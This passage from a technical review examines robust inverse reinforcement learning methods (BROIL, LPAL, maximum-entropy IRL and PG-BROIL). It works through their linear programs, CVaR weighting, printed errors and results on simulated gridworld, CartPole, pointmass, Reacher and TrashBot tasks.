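This is feature matching again, with the largest difference in place of Euclidean distance. The worst-case margin can never be positive, because any improvement under the weights w is a loss under −w. Its best possible value is zero, which the agent reaches by matching the demonstrator exactly. In the example with the clumsy demonstrator, this version reproduces the clumsy route's feature counts instead of improving on them by 0.41.

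Maximin feature matching can even make an agent take longer than it needs to reach the exit. Suppose the demonstrator walks from the centre to the exit through two white cells, for a white count of 1.95, and the agent starts in the bottom middle cell, next to the exit. Going straight to the exit gives a white count of 1, so to match the demonstrator, the agent has to step back to the centre and return on about half of its trips. This detour is wasteful if white cells carry a penalty, but the L1 ball also contains a reward function that makes white cells valuable, and the method guards against that possibility too.

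The linear program in the appendix of Brown and colleagues' paper has a sign error. As printed, its constraints force the difference in counts to be the same number B for every feature, instead of keeping each difference between −B and B. The error is harmless in their gridworld if exact matching is possible there. The demonstrator never enters red, so the agent's red count can't be lower than the demonstrator's, and B can't be negative. Both versions therefore have their optimum at an exact match.

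Allowing both signs is a fair way to run LPAL without prior knowledge. Syed and colleagues recommend adding the negative of every feature in that case, which leads to the same program. But allowing both signs removes LPAL's main advantage over feature matching, its ability to outperform the demonstrator.

It is less clear whether the agent should have known the signs. Brown and colleagues describe red and white as features with unknown costs, and a user who knew that both were costs could have told LPAL. The agent would then have had no reason to loiter. BROIL learned about the signs from the demonstration, through the posterior, while LPAL used the demonstration only for its feature counts. Running LPAL with and without the signs would have shown how much of BROIL's advantage comes from this difference.

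Knowing the signs doesn't always change how LPAL behaves. In the original nine-cell example, the agent starts further from the exit than the demonstrator and has to collect more of at least one feature. Both versions of LPAL take the shortcut 48% of the time.

### BROIL as maximin over samples

At its most cautious setting, BROIL in regret form has the same structure as LPAL. With λ = 0 and α so close to 1 that the tail lies within a single reward sample, the shortfall variables are no longer needed and the program becomes:

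maximize σ over u and σ, subject to

- the flow constraints and u ≥ 0
- σ ≤ (μ(u) − μ̂_E)ᵀwᵢ for every reward sample i

The three programs differ only in the weight vectors they guard against:

| Method | Weight vectors |
|---|---|
| LPAL, signs known | one per feature, with weight 1 on that feature |
| LPAL, signs unknown | two per feature, with weight +1 and −1 |
| BROIL, λ = 0 and α near 1 | the reward samples |

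The margin is linear in the weights, so a policy that is safe against every vector on a list is also safe against every weighted average of them. With both signs on the list, these averages fill the L1 ball, including the zero vector, under which all policies are equal, so no policy can guarantee a positive margin. Reward samples usually cluster on one side of zero, which leaves room for improvement. With the clumsy demonstrator and the ordinary, costly-steps and severe-red samples from earlier, BROIL at λ = 0 and α = 0.9 takes the shortcut about 90% of the time and beats the demonstrator under all three samples.

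However, pure maximin over samples becomes more pessimistic as the number of samples grows. The Boltzmann likelihood never rules out a reward function, so if the prior covers all weight vectors of length 1, enough samples will come close to every one of them. The worst-case margin then approaches minus the Euclidean distance between the two sets of feature counts, and maximizing it amounts to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. For CVaR with α fixed at 0.95, extra samples only make the estimate of the worst 5% more accurate.

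The risk-averse planner in *Inverse Reward Design* also fits this scheme. It plans for the worst posterior sample, and its reference point plays the role of the demonstrator's feature counts. Brown and colleagues describe two other methods as related, one from *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) and the other Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016). Both plan for a regularized worst case, which typically means that extreme reward functions are penalized, and neither balances it against average performance. Huang and colleagues use the absolute return, while GAIL uses the return relative to the demonstrator.

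### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many different policies can have the same feature counts, so feature matching alone doesn't determine what the agent should do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrator's counts. In a task without chance, the probability of a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ is then

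P(ζ) ∝ exp(θᵀf_ζ)

Here θ holds the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely. The algorithm fits θ by maximizing the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts, so these counts match at the optimum.

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, whereas the Boltzmann likelihood in BROIL's posterior assigns them to single actions. From the top left corner of the nine-cell grid, three equally short routes lead to the exit through white cells only. The maximum-entropy model makes them equally likely. Under the Boltzmann model with a large β, the one route that starts to the right has probability one half, and the two that start downwards have probability one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw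 of action-based models, because policies with the same expected reward can have different probabilities.

They developed the method to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual one, compared with 77.7% for the best action-based version.

Random behaviour is useful in a model of taxi drivers, who don't all take the same route, but less useful in instructions for a robot. Suppose the learned weights are −0.1 for white and −0.99 for red, and the exponent is multiplied by β = 10, as in Brown and colleagues' test. A path with two unnecessary white steps is still 14% as likely as the direct one, and a grid can have many such paths.

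### The ambiguous-demonstration gridworld

Brown and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid with red and white cells, an exit in the bottom right corner and γ = 0.95. As in the nine-cell grid, moves never fail, and the single demonstration stays on white cells and doesn't show how bad red cells are. It includes no actions in the top right, where the shortest path to the exit goes through red cells.

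They drew the reward samples with a random walk through the weight vectors, using these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Samples drawn | 2,000 |
| β | 10 |
| Standard deviation of each proposed step | 0.2 |
| Share of proposed steps accepted | about 40% |
| Samples discarded at the start | 500 |
| Samples kept after that | every fifth |
| Length of each weight vector | 1 |

The result plots show about 300 reward samples. Discarding the first 500 of 2,000 samples and keeping every fifth of the rest leaves exactly 300, so BROIL probably used 300 samples here. The worst 5% would then be 15 samples instead of 100. This may still be enough, because the two weights form a vector of length 1, whose only unknown is its angle.

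With α = 0.95, the methods produced these policies:

| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| LPAL, signs unknown | avoids red, but moves very randomly and doesn't always reach the exit quickly |
| Maximum entropy | moves very randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |
| BROIL, return form, λ = 0 | takes the shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL, regret form, λ = 0 | avoids red completely |
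| BROIL, regret form, higher λ | becomes more willing to cross red |
| BROIL, either form, λ = 1 | takes the shortcut through red |

The return form's policy crosses red cells even at its most cautious setting because its tail includes reward samples in which white cells carry a large penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one. The same reason applied in the earlier example with penalized steps.

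The return form also departs from the demonstrated action at one cell. Brown and colleagues attribute this to their fairly small β. With a large β, the policy follows the demonstration everywhere.

### Sorted returns and the efficient curve

Brown and colleagues then computed each policy's return under every reward sample and sorted the results from worst to best. The return form of BROIL had the flattest curve, so its return depended least on which reward function was right. The regret form stayed closer to the demonstrator's returns. When they used baseline regret instead of return, the regret form did better in the worst cases. They report that both forms clearly outperformed LPAL and maximum entropy.

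Each policy's results are sorted separately, so the tenth-worst sampled reward function for one policy can differ from the tenth-worst for another. A policy whose curve is higher everywhere has a higher mean and a higher CVaR at every α, but it can still do worse under some individual reward functions.

The efficient curve for the regret form has four policies, one each for λ below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.7, and from 0.7 upwards. On the plot, mean regret ranges from about −0.6 to 0.6 and CVaR from about −0.6 to 0. The best policies therefore beat the demonstrator on average over the posterior, but barely, if at all, in the tail. LPAL and maximum entropy lie below the curve, and Brown and colleagues conclude that BROIL "dominates" them in both expected return and robustness.

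### How much the dominance result means

BROIL could not have lost this comparison, because Brown and colleagues scored all policies on the reward samples that BROIL had optimized for, and no policy can lie above the efficient curve on those samples. The comparison could only show how far below the curve the other policies lie. The paper shows this only in a plot for one small map, which Brown and colleagues constructed "to clearly showcase the benefits of BROIL".

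LPAL and maximum entropy also never used the posterior on which they were scored, so the test can't separate the benefit of having a posterior from the benefit of optimizing CVaR. It would help to add one policy that plans for the worst reward sample and another that plans optimally for the reward weights learned by the maximum-entropy method. The second policy would not wander, because it would plan with the learned reward instead of following the model's random paths.

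The implementation may also have made the maximum-entropy policy more random than necessary. Brown and colleagues fixed the length of its weight vector at 1 and used β = 10, so the algorithm could adjust the ratio of the two weights but not their size. If the demonstration is an optimal path for some reward function, larger weights in the same ratio as that function's would match the demonstration more closely and make the policy less random. Brown and colleagues did, however, try several settings for this method and keep those that performed best.

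Brown and colleagues did not score any policy in the experiment under a true reward. They explain that they wanted to understand the differences between the methods without committing to a particular true reward. This is reasonable, since the choice of reward could decide the result, just as the penalty for red cells decides the best route in the nine-cell grid.

Averaging over the posterior avoids this arbitrary choice but assumes that the posterior is right. A more demanding test would draw many true rewards from the prior, generate a demonstration for each, run every method on it and score the policies under the reward that produced the demonstration. If the simulated demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model with the assumed β, the average result should agree with scoring on the posterior. The test would be more informative with demonstrators who behave differently, because BROIL would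 then guard against poor performance under the wrong reward functions. The notebook for this gridworld in the code released by Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) would be a convenient starting point.

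## Policy gradients for continuous control

BROIL's linear program has a variable for every state-action pair and requires every transition probability. This works for a grid, but the state of a two-joint robot arm consists of at least four numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each into 100 steps gives 100 million states, and with ten levels of torque per joint, the program would have 10 billion variables. Engineers also rarely have transition probabilities for an arm, although they may have a simulator. Brown and colleagues suggested approximate linear programming or policy gradients for such tasks. Javed and colleagues chose policy gradients and called the result PG-BROIL.

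### How policy gradients work

A policy gradient method doesn't list the states. It uses a policy π_θ with adjustable parameters θ, typically a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the probabilities of the actions. The algorithm runs the policy, records what happens, and changes θ so that actions that turned out well become more probable. The gradient of the return v is

∇v = E[Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ)]

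The advantage A(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s, minus the return from letting the policy choose the action. The log-probability of a run is a sum of one term per action and one per transition. Only the action terms depend on θ, so transition probabilities do not appear in the gradient formula. The algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from a batch of recorded runs, called rollouts, without a model of the environment.

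### One update of PG-BROIL

PG-BROIL starts with a list of reward samples and their probabilities pᵢ, as BROIL does, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of rollouts.
2. Add up the rewards of each rollout under every reward sample, and average over the rollouts to estimate the policy's return vᵢ under sample i.
3. Try each of the N values vᵢ as σ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and keep the one that gives the highest value.
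4. Compute a weight for every recorded action, w(s, a) = Σ pᵢ cᵢ Aᵢ(s, a). Here Aᵢ is the advantage under reward sample i, and cᵢ is λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ and λ otherwise.
5. Move θ a small step in the direction of Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · w(sₜ, aₜ), averaged over the rollouts.

Step 4 treats σ as fixed, although σ depends on the policy. The envelope theorem justifies this because σ already maximizes the formula, so a small change in σ has no first-order effect. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes this for a similar CVaR gradient. With finitely many reward samples, the formula has a kink at σ, and the sample at the kink needs extra care.

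For the ten returns from −12 to 5 used earlier, with α = 0.8, λ = 0.5 and σ = −7, the factor cᵢ is 3 for the two worst samples and 0.5 for the rest. Multiplying by pᵢ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.3 and 0.05, the same as in the pessimistic posterior that BROIL's score implies.

The advantage is linear in the reward, so w is also the advantage under the single reward function Σ pᵢcᵢRᵢ. Each update is an ordinary policy gradient step for one averaged reward function, and the algorithm recomputes the average after every batch. At λ = 1, all cᵢ equal 1 and the algorithm optimizes the mean reward. At λ = 0, only the samples in the tail count, so actions become more probable if they have a high advantage under the reward functions for which the current policy does badly.

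### The PPO version

Javed and colleagues used this plain form for CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. For their other tasks they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that reuses each batch for several gradient steps. PPO prevents these steps from changing the policy too much by maximizing

min(ρw, (1 + ε)w) if w ≥ 0, and min(ρw, (1 − ε)w) if w < 0

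averaged over the recorded actions. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε = 0.2, as in these experiments, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as probable. Standard PPO uses the advantage in this formula, and PG-BROIL replaces it with w.

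The limit also helps here because σ and the factors cᵢ apply to the policy that produced the batch, and a policy far from that one could have different reward samples in its tail. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which applies CVaR to chance outcomes in walking robots, also uses PPO because direct updates with the plain gradient proved fragile.

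### Every rollout serves every reward sample

Collecting rollouts is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning, and PG-BROIL needs no more of them than a risk-neutral method. Javed and colleagues' standard setting is 4,000 environment steps per batch. With 20 sampled reward functions, the algorithm evaluates 80,000 rewards from those same steps. If the reward functions are linear in the features, it can compute all 20 returns from one set of feature counts.

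Sharing the rollouts also makes it easier to tell which samples belong in the tail. If the robot happens to reach its goal unusually fast in one batch, and all reward samples value the goal equally, the estimated returns all rise by the same amount and stay in the same order.

Methods that apply CVaR to chance outcomes use their data less efficiently, because they learn only from the worst rollouts. With 20 rollouts per batch and a tail of 10%, only two contribute to the gradient. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that the agent therefore cannot learn from its successes, a problem known as "blindness to success". They add that the gradient can vanish when all the worst rollouts have the same return, because it weights each one by the difference between its return and the VaR, which is then zero.

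Luo and Delage's remedy is to add a second gradient that improves VaR at all levels within the tail, since CVaR is the average of these values. VaR is hard to optimize when the reward is uncertain, but for chance outcomes a step-by-step recursion can learn from all the data. They tested the method in a maze whose shortest route crosses a cell with a very noisy reward. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the combined method quickly learned to take the longer, safe route. Luo and Delage leave open whether the updates for the VaR part converge from an arbitrary starting point. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, still count blindness to success among the main difficulties of the field.

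PG-BROIL avoids this problem because its tail consists of reward functions, not rollouts. The agent can still learn from a successful rollout which actions work well under the worst reward functions. However, the tail may contain only a few reward functions, or just one.

### Too much weight at the threshold

The factor cᵢ, as printed by Javed and colleagues, is too large for the reward sample at the threshold. They do not discuss this, and the figures below were calculated from their formula for this report.

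The weights that CVaR puts on the reward samples must sum to 1, since CVaR is a mean under a reweighted posterior. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, state this condition for coherent risk measures in general. With a finite list, σ equals the return v_k of some sample k and moves with it. If no other sample has exactly this return, then close to the current policy

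CVaR = v_k − Σ pᵢ(v_k − vᵢ)/(1 − α), summed over the samples with vᵢ < v_k

Differentiating gives each sample below the threshold a weight of pᵢ/(1 − α). Sample k gets the remaining weight, 1 − Σ pᵢ/(1 − α), but the printed rule gives it the full p_k/(1 − α).

The difference is large when there are few samples. In CartPole, Javed and colleagues used seven reward hypotheses and α = 0.95. If the hypotheses are equally probable, the tail lies entirely within the worst one, which should have a weight of 1. The printed rule gives it (1/7)/0.05 = 2.86. The agent is then more cautious than λ suggests, because the effective weight on the mean is λ/(λ + 2.86(1 − λ)):

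| λ as set | Effective λ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |

In this case the error only relabels the points on the trade-off curve. When the tail contains several samples, it also changes their relative weights. For the ten returns at α = 0.75, the three worst samples should have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the printed rule gives each 0.4.

A related problem arises when the tail contains a whole number of samples. With 20 equally probable samples and α = 0.95, the worst and second-worst returns give the same value in step 3, so rounding errors may determine which one the algorithm picks as σ. If it picks the second-worst, both samples get a weight of 1, for a total of 2. With 2,000 samples, one sample too many would add only 0.01 to the total. Giving the threshold sample the remaining weight would fix the error for any number of samples.

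### Instability near λ = 0

Javed and colleagues found that training can become unstable when λ is close to 0. In a task where a simulated robot steers around terrain of uncertain cost, the policy trained at λ = 0 was dominated by the one trained at λ = 0.2. They attribute this to an excessive focus on tail risk and suggest the likely cause is the indicator function, the on-off rule that decides whether a sample is in the tail.

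The nine-cell grid shows how such a rule can make the updates oscillate. With the ordinary, costly-steps and severe-red samples, α = 0.9 and λ = 0, CVaR is highest when the probability x of taking the shortcut is 0.805. The slope of CVaR with respect to x is +6.09 just below this value, where costly steps is the worst sample, and −7.74 just above it, where severe red is the worst. Because the slope doesn't shrink as x approaches 0.805, an algorithm that moves x by 0.01 times the slope keeps jumping between about 0.73 and 0.87. At λ = 0.8, the mean return steadies the updates, and x stays between about 0.80 and 0.82. A smaller step size would also help, but it would slow training.

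The weighting error may add to the instability. In the terrain task, the reward samples differ only in the uncertain area. If no rollout in a batch enters it, all samples give the same return, so every sample is at the threshold. With α = 0.96 and λ = 0, the printed weights then sum to 25 instead of 1. If a rollout does enter the area, the worst sample, with probability 0.05, gets a weight of 1.25. The update size could therefore change by a factor of 20 from one batch to the next, unless the code rescales it.

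### Entropic risk

Javed and colleagues also tried a smooth alternative to CVaR, the entropic risk measure:

ERM = −(1/c) · log E[exp(−cX)]

X is the policy's return, and a higher c means more caution. In the gradient, the factor for sample i becomes λ + (1 − λ) · exp(−cvᵢ)/E[exp(−cv)]. At λ = 0, the weights pᵢ exp(−cvᵢ)/Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−cvⱼ) form a softmax, which always sums to 1 and changes gradually with the returns. For four of the ten returns, the weights at λ = 0 are:

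| Return | CVaR, α = 0.8 | Entropic, c = 0.1 | Entropic, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| −7 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

As c goes to 0, the weights approach the original probabilities, and as c grows, they concentrate on the worst sample. Unlike α, c depends on the units of the reward, so if all rewards double, c has to be halved to keep the same weights.

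The results were similar to those with CVaR. In CartPole, training was about as stable. In the terrain task, the robot cut across the edge of the uncertain area at λ = 0 and 0.2, while with CVaR it avoided the area entirely. In a simulated trash-collecting task, the best λ was 0.7, compared with 0.8 for CVaR.

The smooth measure made little difference, which suggests that the on-off rule was not the main cause of the instability. Other possible causes include noisy return estimates and too few reward samples in the tail. But the CartPole test is weak evidence because it used c = 0.001. At that setting, a sample whose return is 1,000 lower than another's has its relative probability multiplied by only 2.7, so the agent may have been close to risk-neutral.

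### No guarantee of the best policy

The linear program finds the best policy for the given reward samples because the score is concave in the occupancies, and averaging two occupancies mixes their behaviours. The score is generally not concave in the parameters of a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a third behaviour that is worse than either.

Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty in a related problem, where the posterior is over transition probabilities. They prove that their policy gradient method approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. At a stationary point, no small change in the parameters improves the objective to first order. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/√r, where T is the number of updates and r is the number of samples per gradient estimate.

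An algorithm can also stall far from any good policy. Suppose the agent in the nine-cell grid takes the shortcut with probability x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient with respect to θ contains the factor x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 but only 0.001 at x = 0.999. An agent that almost always takes the shortcut will therefore learn very slowly to avoid it, however bad red is.

The trade-off curve also loses its guarantee. With an exact solver, another policy can dominate the one for λ = 0 only if the two tie on CVaR. With PG-BROIL, a lower λ can give a policy with both a lower mean and a lower CVaR. A user can train from several random starting points and keep the policy with the best score, which can be computed without knowing the true reward. On a small grid, the linear program could show how far PG-BROIL falls short of the optimum, but all six of Javed and colleagues' experiments use tasks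 too large for the linear program.

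## Results in simulated robot control and an Atari game

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on six simulated tasks. In three, they gave the agent a probability distribution over rewards to see how its behaviour changed with λ. In the other three, the agent had to infer the rewards from ranked demonstrations, and they compared PG-BROIL with five other imitation learning methods.

### CartPole

Javed and colleagues replaced CartPole's usual reward with b times the cart's position, where the position is zero at the centre of the track and negative on the left. The weight b takes seven values from −1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2, presumably with equal probability. The mean of b is −0.4, so the expected reward is positive on the left, but the actual reward there is negative if b is 0.2. At the centre, the reward is zero for every value of b.

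As λ falls, the agent gives up mean return for a better CVaR. The exact solution is simpler than a gradual trade-off, however. Let X be the expected sum of the cart's positions over an episode, so that the return under each hypothesis is bX. An agent that stays on the left has a mean return of 0.4|X| and a worst return of −0.2|X|. At α = 0.95, the worst return is also the CVaR, and therefore

score = λ · 0.4|X| − (1 − λ) · 0.2|X| = (0.6λ − 0.2)|X|

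The agent should go as far left as it can for as long as it can when λ is above 1/3, and keep X at zero when λ is below 1/3. If the trained policies change gradually with λ, the cause is imperfect training. The printed gradient also gives the threshold sample too much weight, which would move the switch between the two behaviors from λ = 0.33 to 0.59.

This reward includes no term for keeping the pole upright. An agent that drops the pole immediately, with the cart still near the centre, also has a return of about zero under every hypothesis. The CartPole experiment therefore shows that the algorithm responds to λ, but not that a cautious agent still balances the pole.

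### Pointmass navigation

Here the agent steers a point across a plane to a known goal. It applies forces in the four cardinal directions, and drag and random noise affect its motion. Gray regions of uncertain cost lie on the map. Javed and colleagues compare them to grass, which is usually easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. The reward penalizes distance from the goal at every step and adds an uncertain term b in the gray regions:

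| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean of b is +5, so crossing is favourable on average, with a 5% chance of a very large penalty.

The printed reward function has the wrong sign for b. It reads

R(s) = −(‖s − g‖² + b · 1_gray)

where g is the goal and 1_gray is 1 in a gray region and 0 elsewhere. With this formula, b = −500 would be a bonus of 500, and crossing would cost 5 per step on average. To match the description in the text, the reward has to be −‖s − g‖² + b · 1_gray.

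At high λ, the robot cut straight through the gray terrain. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the terrain, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided almost all of it. With the corrected sign and α = 0.96, one step in the gray region adds

5λ − 500(1 − λ) = 505λ − 500

to the score. This is negative for every λ below 0.99. At λ = 0.8, for example, a gray step costs 96, although its mean reward is +5. Over nearly the whole range of λ, the robot therefore has a reason to cross only if the shortcut saves enough distance cost.

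In this task, the policy trained at λ = 0.2 dominated the one trained at λ = 0. The penalty for a gray step is 500 at λ = 0 and 399 at λ = 0.2, so the best behaviour is similar at both settings, and the difference in results must come from unstable training.

### Reacher

Reacher is a simulated two-link arm that moves in a plane. The agent applies torque to both joints to bring the tip to a goal, and receives a penalty that depends on the distance from the tip to the goal. Javed and colleagues added a red circle where the reward is uncertain. There the arm gets a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.1. The circle could represent an area of a table with objects that are probably sturdy but might be fragile.

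Each step inside the circle changes the reward by 0.8 · 2 − 0.1 · 2 = +1.4 on average. As λ fell, the arm entered the circle in a smaller share of episodes. At α = 0.9, a step inside adds 1.4λ − 2(1 − λ) to the score, which is negative below λ = 0.59, so an exact solver would also enter less often at low λ. The paper reports only the share of episodes with an entry for this task, so readers can see that the arm became more cautious but not how much return it gave up.

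### A tail with one hypothesis in it

In all three tasks, the worst hypothesis is at least as probable as the tail is large, so the tail contains nothing else:

| Task | α | Tail | Probability of worst hypothesis | CVaR equals worst return if α is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.95 | 5% | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Pointmass | 0.96 | 4% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 10% | 10% | 0.90 |

CVaR is then the return under the worst hypothesis, and raising α further would change nothing. These experiments therefore test a blend of mean and worst-case return, and could not show any advantage of CVaR over maximin because the two are identical here.

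A slightly lower α would have made a difference in pointmass navigation. At α = 0.9, the tail contains −500 and −40, so the CVaR of a gray step is −270. At α = 0.8, the tail also includes half the probability of b = 0, which raises the CVaR to −135.

The first task with learned rewards, TrashBot, has the same problem, because 20 reward samples at α = 0.95 leave only one in the tail. The other two tasks have two samples in the tail. Using more would have been easy. The samples came from Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), a method for inferring rewards from preferences between demonstrations. Its developers, Brown, Coleman and colleagues, report drawing 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

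### The five baselines

For the tasks with learned rewards, the agent received pairs of demonstrations and was told which of each pair was better. The comparison methods used this information differently:

| Method | What it learns from | What it optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | better demonstration of each pair | agreement with the demonstrated actions |
| GAIL | better demonstration of each pair | similarity to the demonstrations, as judged by a trained classifier |
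| Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) | better demonstration of each pair | as GAIL, with extra weight on the worst rollouts |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | both demonstrations and the preference | return under the most likely reward function |
| Bayesian REX | both demonstrations and the preference | return under the mean of the reward samples |

The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most informative because PG-BROIL gets its reward samples from the same method and, at λ = 1, optimizes the same mean reward. Any systematic difference between them should therefore come from the weight PG-BROIL puts on the worst samples. The first three baselines differ from PG-BROIL in much more than how they handle risk, and they do not use the worse demonstrations.

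### TrashBot

TrashBot moves like the point in the navigation task, but without random noise. It should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the surrounding gray border. Whenever it picks up a piece, a new one appears at a random place in the white area. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce the demonstrations, and the agent received three preferences between them. These were meant to teach that picking up trash is good, being in the gray border is bad, and collecting more trash with less time in the border is better.

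The reward has three binary features: being in the gray area, being in the white area, and picking up trash. An agent could conclude that it should simply stay in the white area, because time there is correlated with a demonstration being preferred, even though it isn't the purpose of the task.

Javed and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested it on 100 episodes of 100 steps per seed. The results are means and standard deviations, with λ = 0.8 for PG-BROIL:

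| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| Preference-based RL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |

PG-BROIL collected about two and a half times as much trash as behavioural cloning, the best baseline on that measure. Behavioural cloning sometimes circled the trash without picking it up, because one of the demonstrations did this. RAIL guards against bad outcomes caused by randomness in the environment, but TrashBot's movements aren't random, so RAIL could do little to help.

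One of the two reward-learning baselines was trained on the most likely reward function, which put a large weight on trash and a small positive weight on white. Javed and colleagues think that training got stuck in a local maximum, where the robot collects the white reward and largely ignores the trash. The other baseline, Bayesian REX, used the mean reward function, which weighted white and trash roughly equally and so gave the agent little incentive to go after trash. That agent wandered over the whole white area and sometimes slid into the gray border at high speed. Many of the individual reward samples have a negative weight on white, so staying in white earns nothing under those samples. Javed and colleagues argue that PG-BROIL went for the trash because it hedged against them.

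This account needs a qualification. If every step is either white or gray, and picking up trash adds its weight on top, the undiscounted return over 100 steps is

100 · w_white + n_gray · (w_gray − w_white) + n_trash · w_trash

where n_gray is the number of gray steps and n_trash the number of pieces collected. The first term is the same for every policy. A positive weight on white can't make idling better than collecting trash, since the robot can collect trash without leaving the white area. With equal weights, however, eight pieces of trash add only 8 units to the 100 that the robot gets for staying in white, and a learning algorithm may find such a small difference hard to detect. The baselines' low scores would then be mainly a failure of training, not of the rewards they optimized.

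The first term does affect PG-BROIL, because it helps determine which sample is the worst. For a robot that stays mostly in white, this will usually be the sample with the lowest weight on white. In the one seed that Javed and colleagues analysed, the weights on white and trash had a correlation of −0.46 across the 20 samples, so the worst sample tends to have a higher than average weight on trash. At λ = 0.8, PG-BROIL gives the worst sample a weight of 0.24 and each of the others 0.04, which may make the value of trash easier to learn. If so, the improvement depends partly on a lucky correlation between the weights. Baseline regret would cancel the first term for demonstrations of the same length, so it might have made a different sample the worst.

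If a step on which the robot picks up trash counts as trash instead of white, a pickup is worth w_trash − w_white, which is close to zero under the mean reward. The problem would then be the mean reward itself, as Javed and colleagues suggest.

A second set of results compares PG-BROIL with GAIL after different amounts of training:

| Method | Environment steps | Trash collected | Steps in gray |
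|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 200,000 | 2.27 ± 1.66 | 5.08 ± 13.01 |
| GAIL | 4.1 million | 2.88 ± 1.66 | 3.73 ± 7.98 |
| GAIL | 16.4 million | 3.32 ± 1.66 | 0.35 ± 1.79 |
| PG-BROIL | 200,000 | 9.20 ± 2.19 | 2.04 ± 5.94 |

GAIL improved on both measures with more training, but even with 82 times as many steps it collected little more than a third as much trash as PG-BROIL. PG-BROIL's advantage in trash collection therefore looks solid.

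PG-BROIL's performance in the gray area is less certain. It spent 2.04 steps there in this comparison and 0.1 in the main one, although both used 200,000 training steps. Chance differences between test episodes are unlikely to explain the gap, because a standard deviation of 5.94 over 100 episodes gives a standard error of about 0.6. At 2.04 steps, PG-BROIL would do worse in gray than preference-based RL and Bayesian REX did in the main comparison. The main results may also mix two kinds of spread, since PG-BROIL's ±0.5 for trash is plausible for differences between seed averages and ±2.19 for differences between single episodes.

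### Reacher with an unfamiliar region

The second task with learned rewards again uses the simulated arm. In the training environment, the red circle is never close to the goal, and no demonstration enters the circle. In the test environments, the goal is at a random position, and the circle sometimes lies between the arm and the goal. Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed BROIL for a similar situation, in which a robot meets something its demonstrations never covered.

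The demonstrations came from another learning agent, saved at different stages of its training. Javed and colleagues picked six with clearly different rewards, ranked them by the true reward, and gave the agent the five preferences between neighbours in the ranking. The learned reward has two binary features, being at the target and being in the uncertain region. All the sampled reward functions put a strongly positive weight on the target, but the weight on the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1.

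They used three seeds, 100 test episodes of 200 steps, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15:

| Method | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Preference-based RL | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

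GAIL and RAIL also spent little time in the uncertain region, but they hardly ever reached the target. Only Bayesian REX came close to PG-BROIL at the target, but it spent about eight times as long in the uncertain region.

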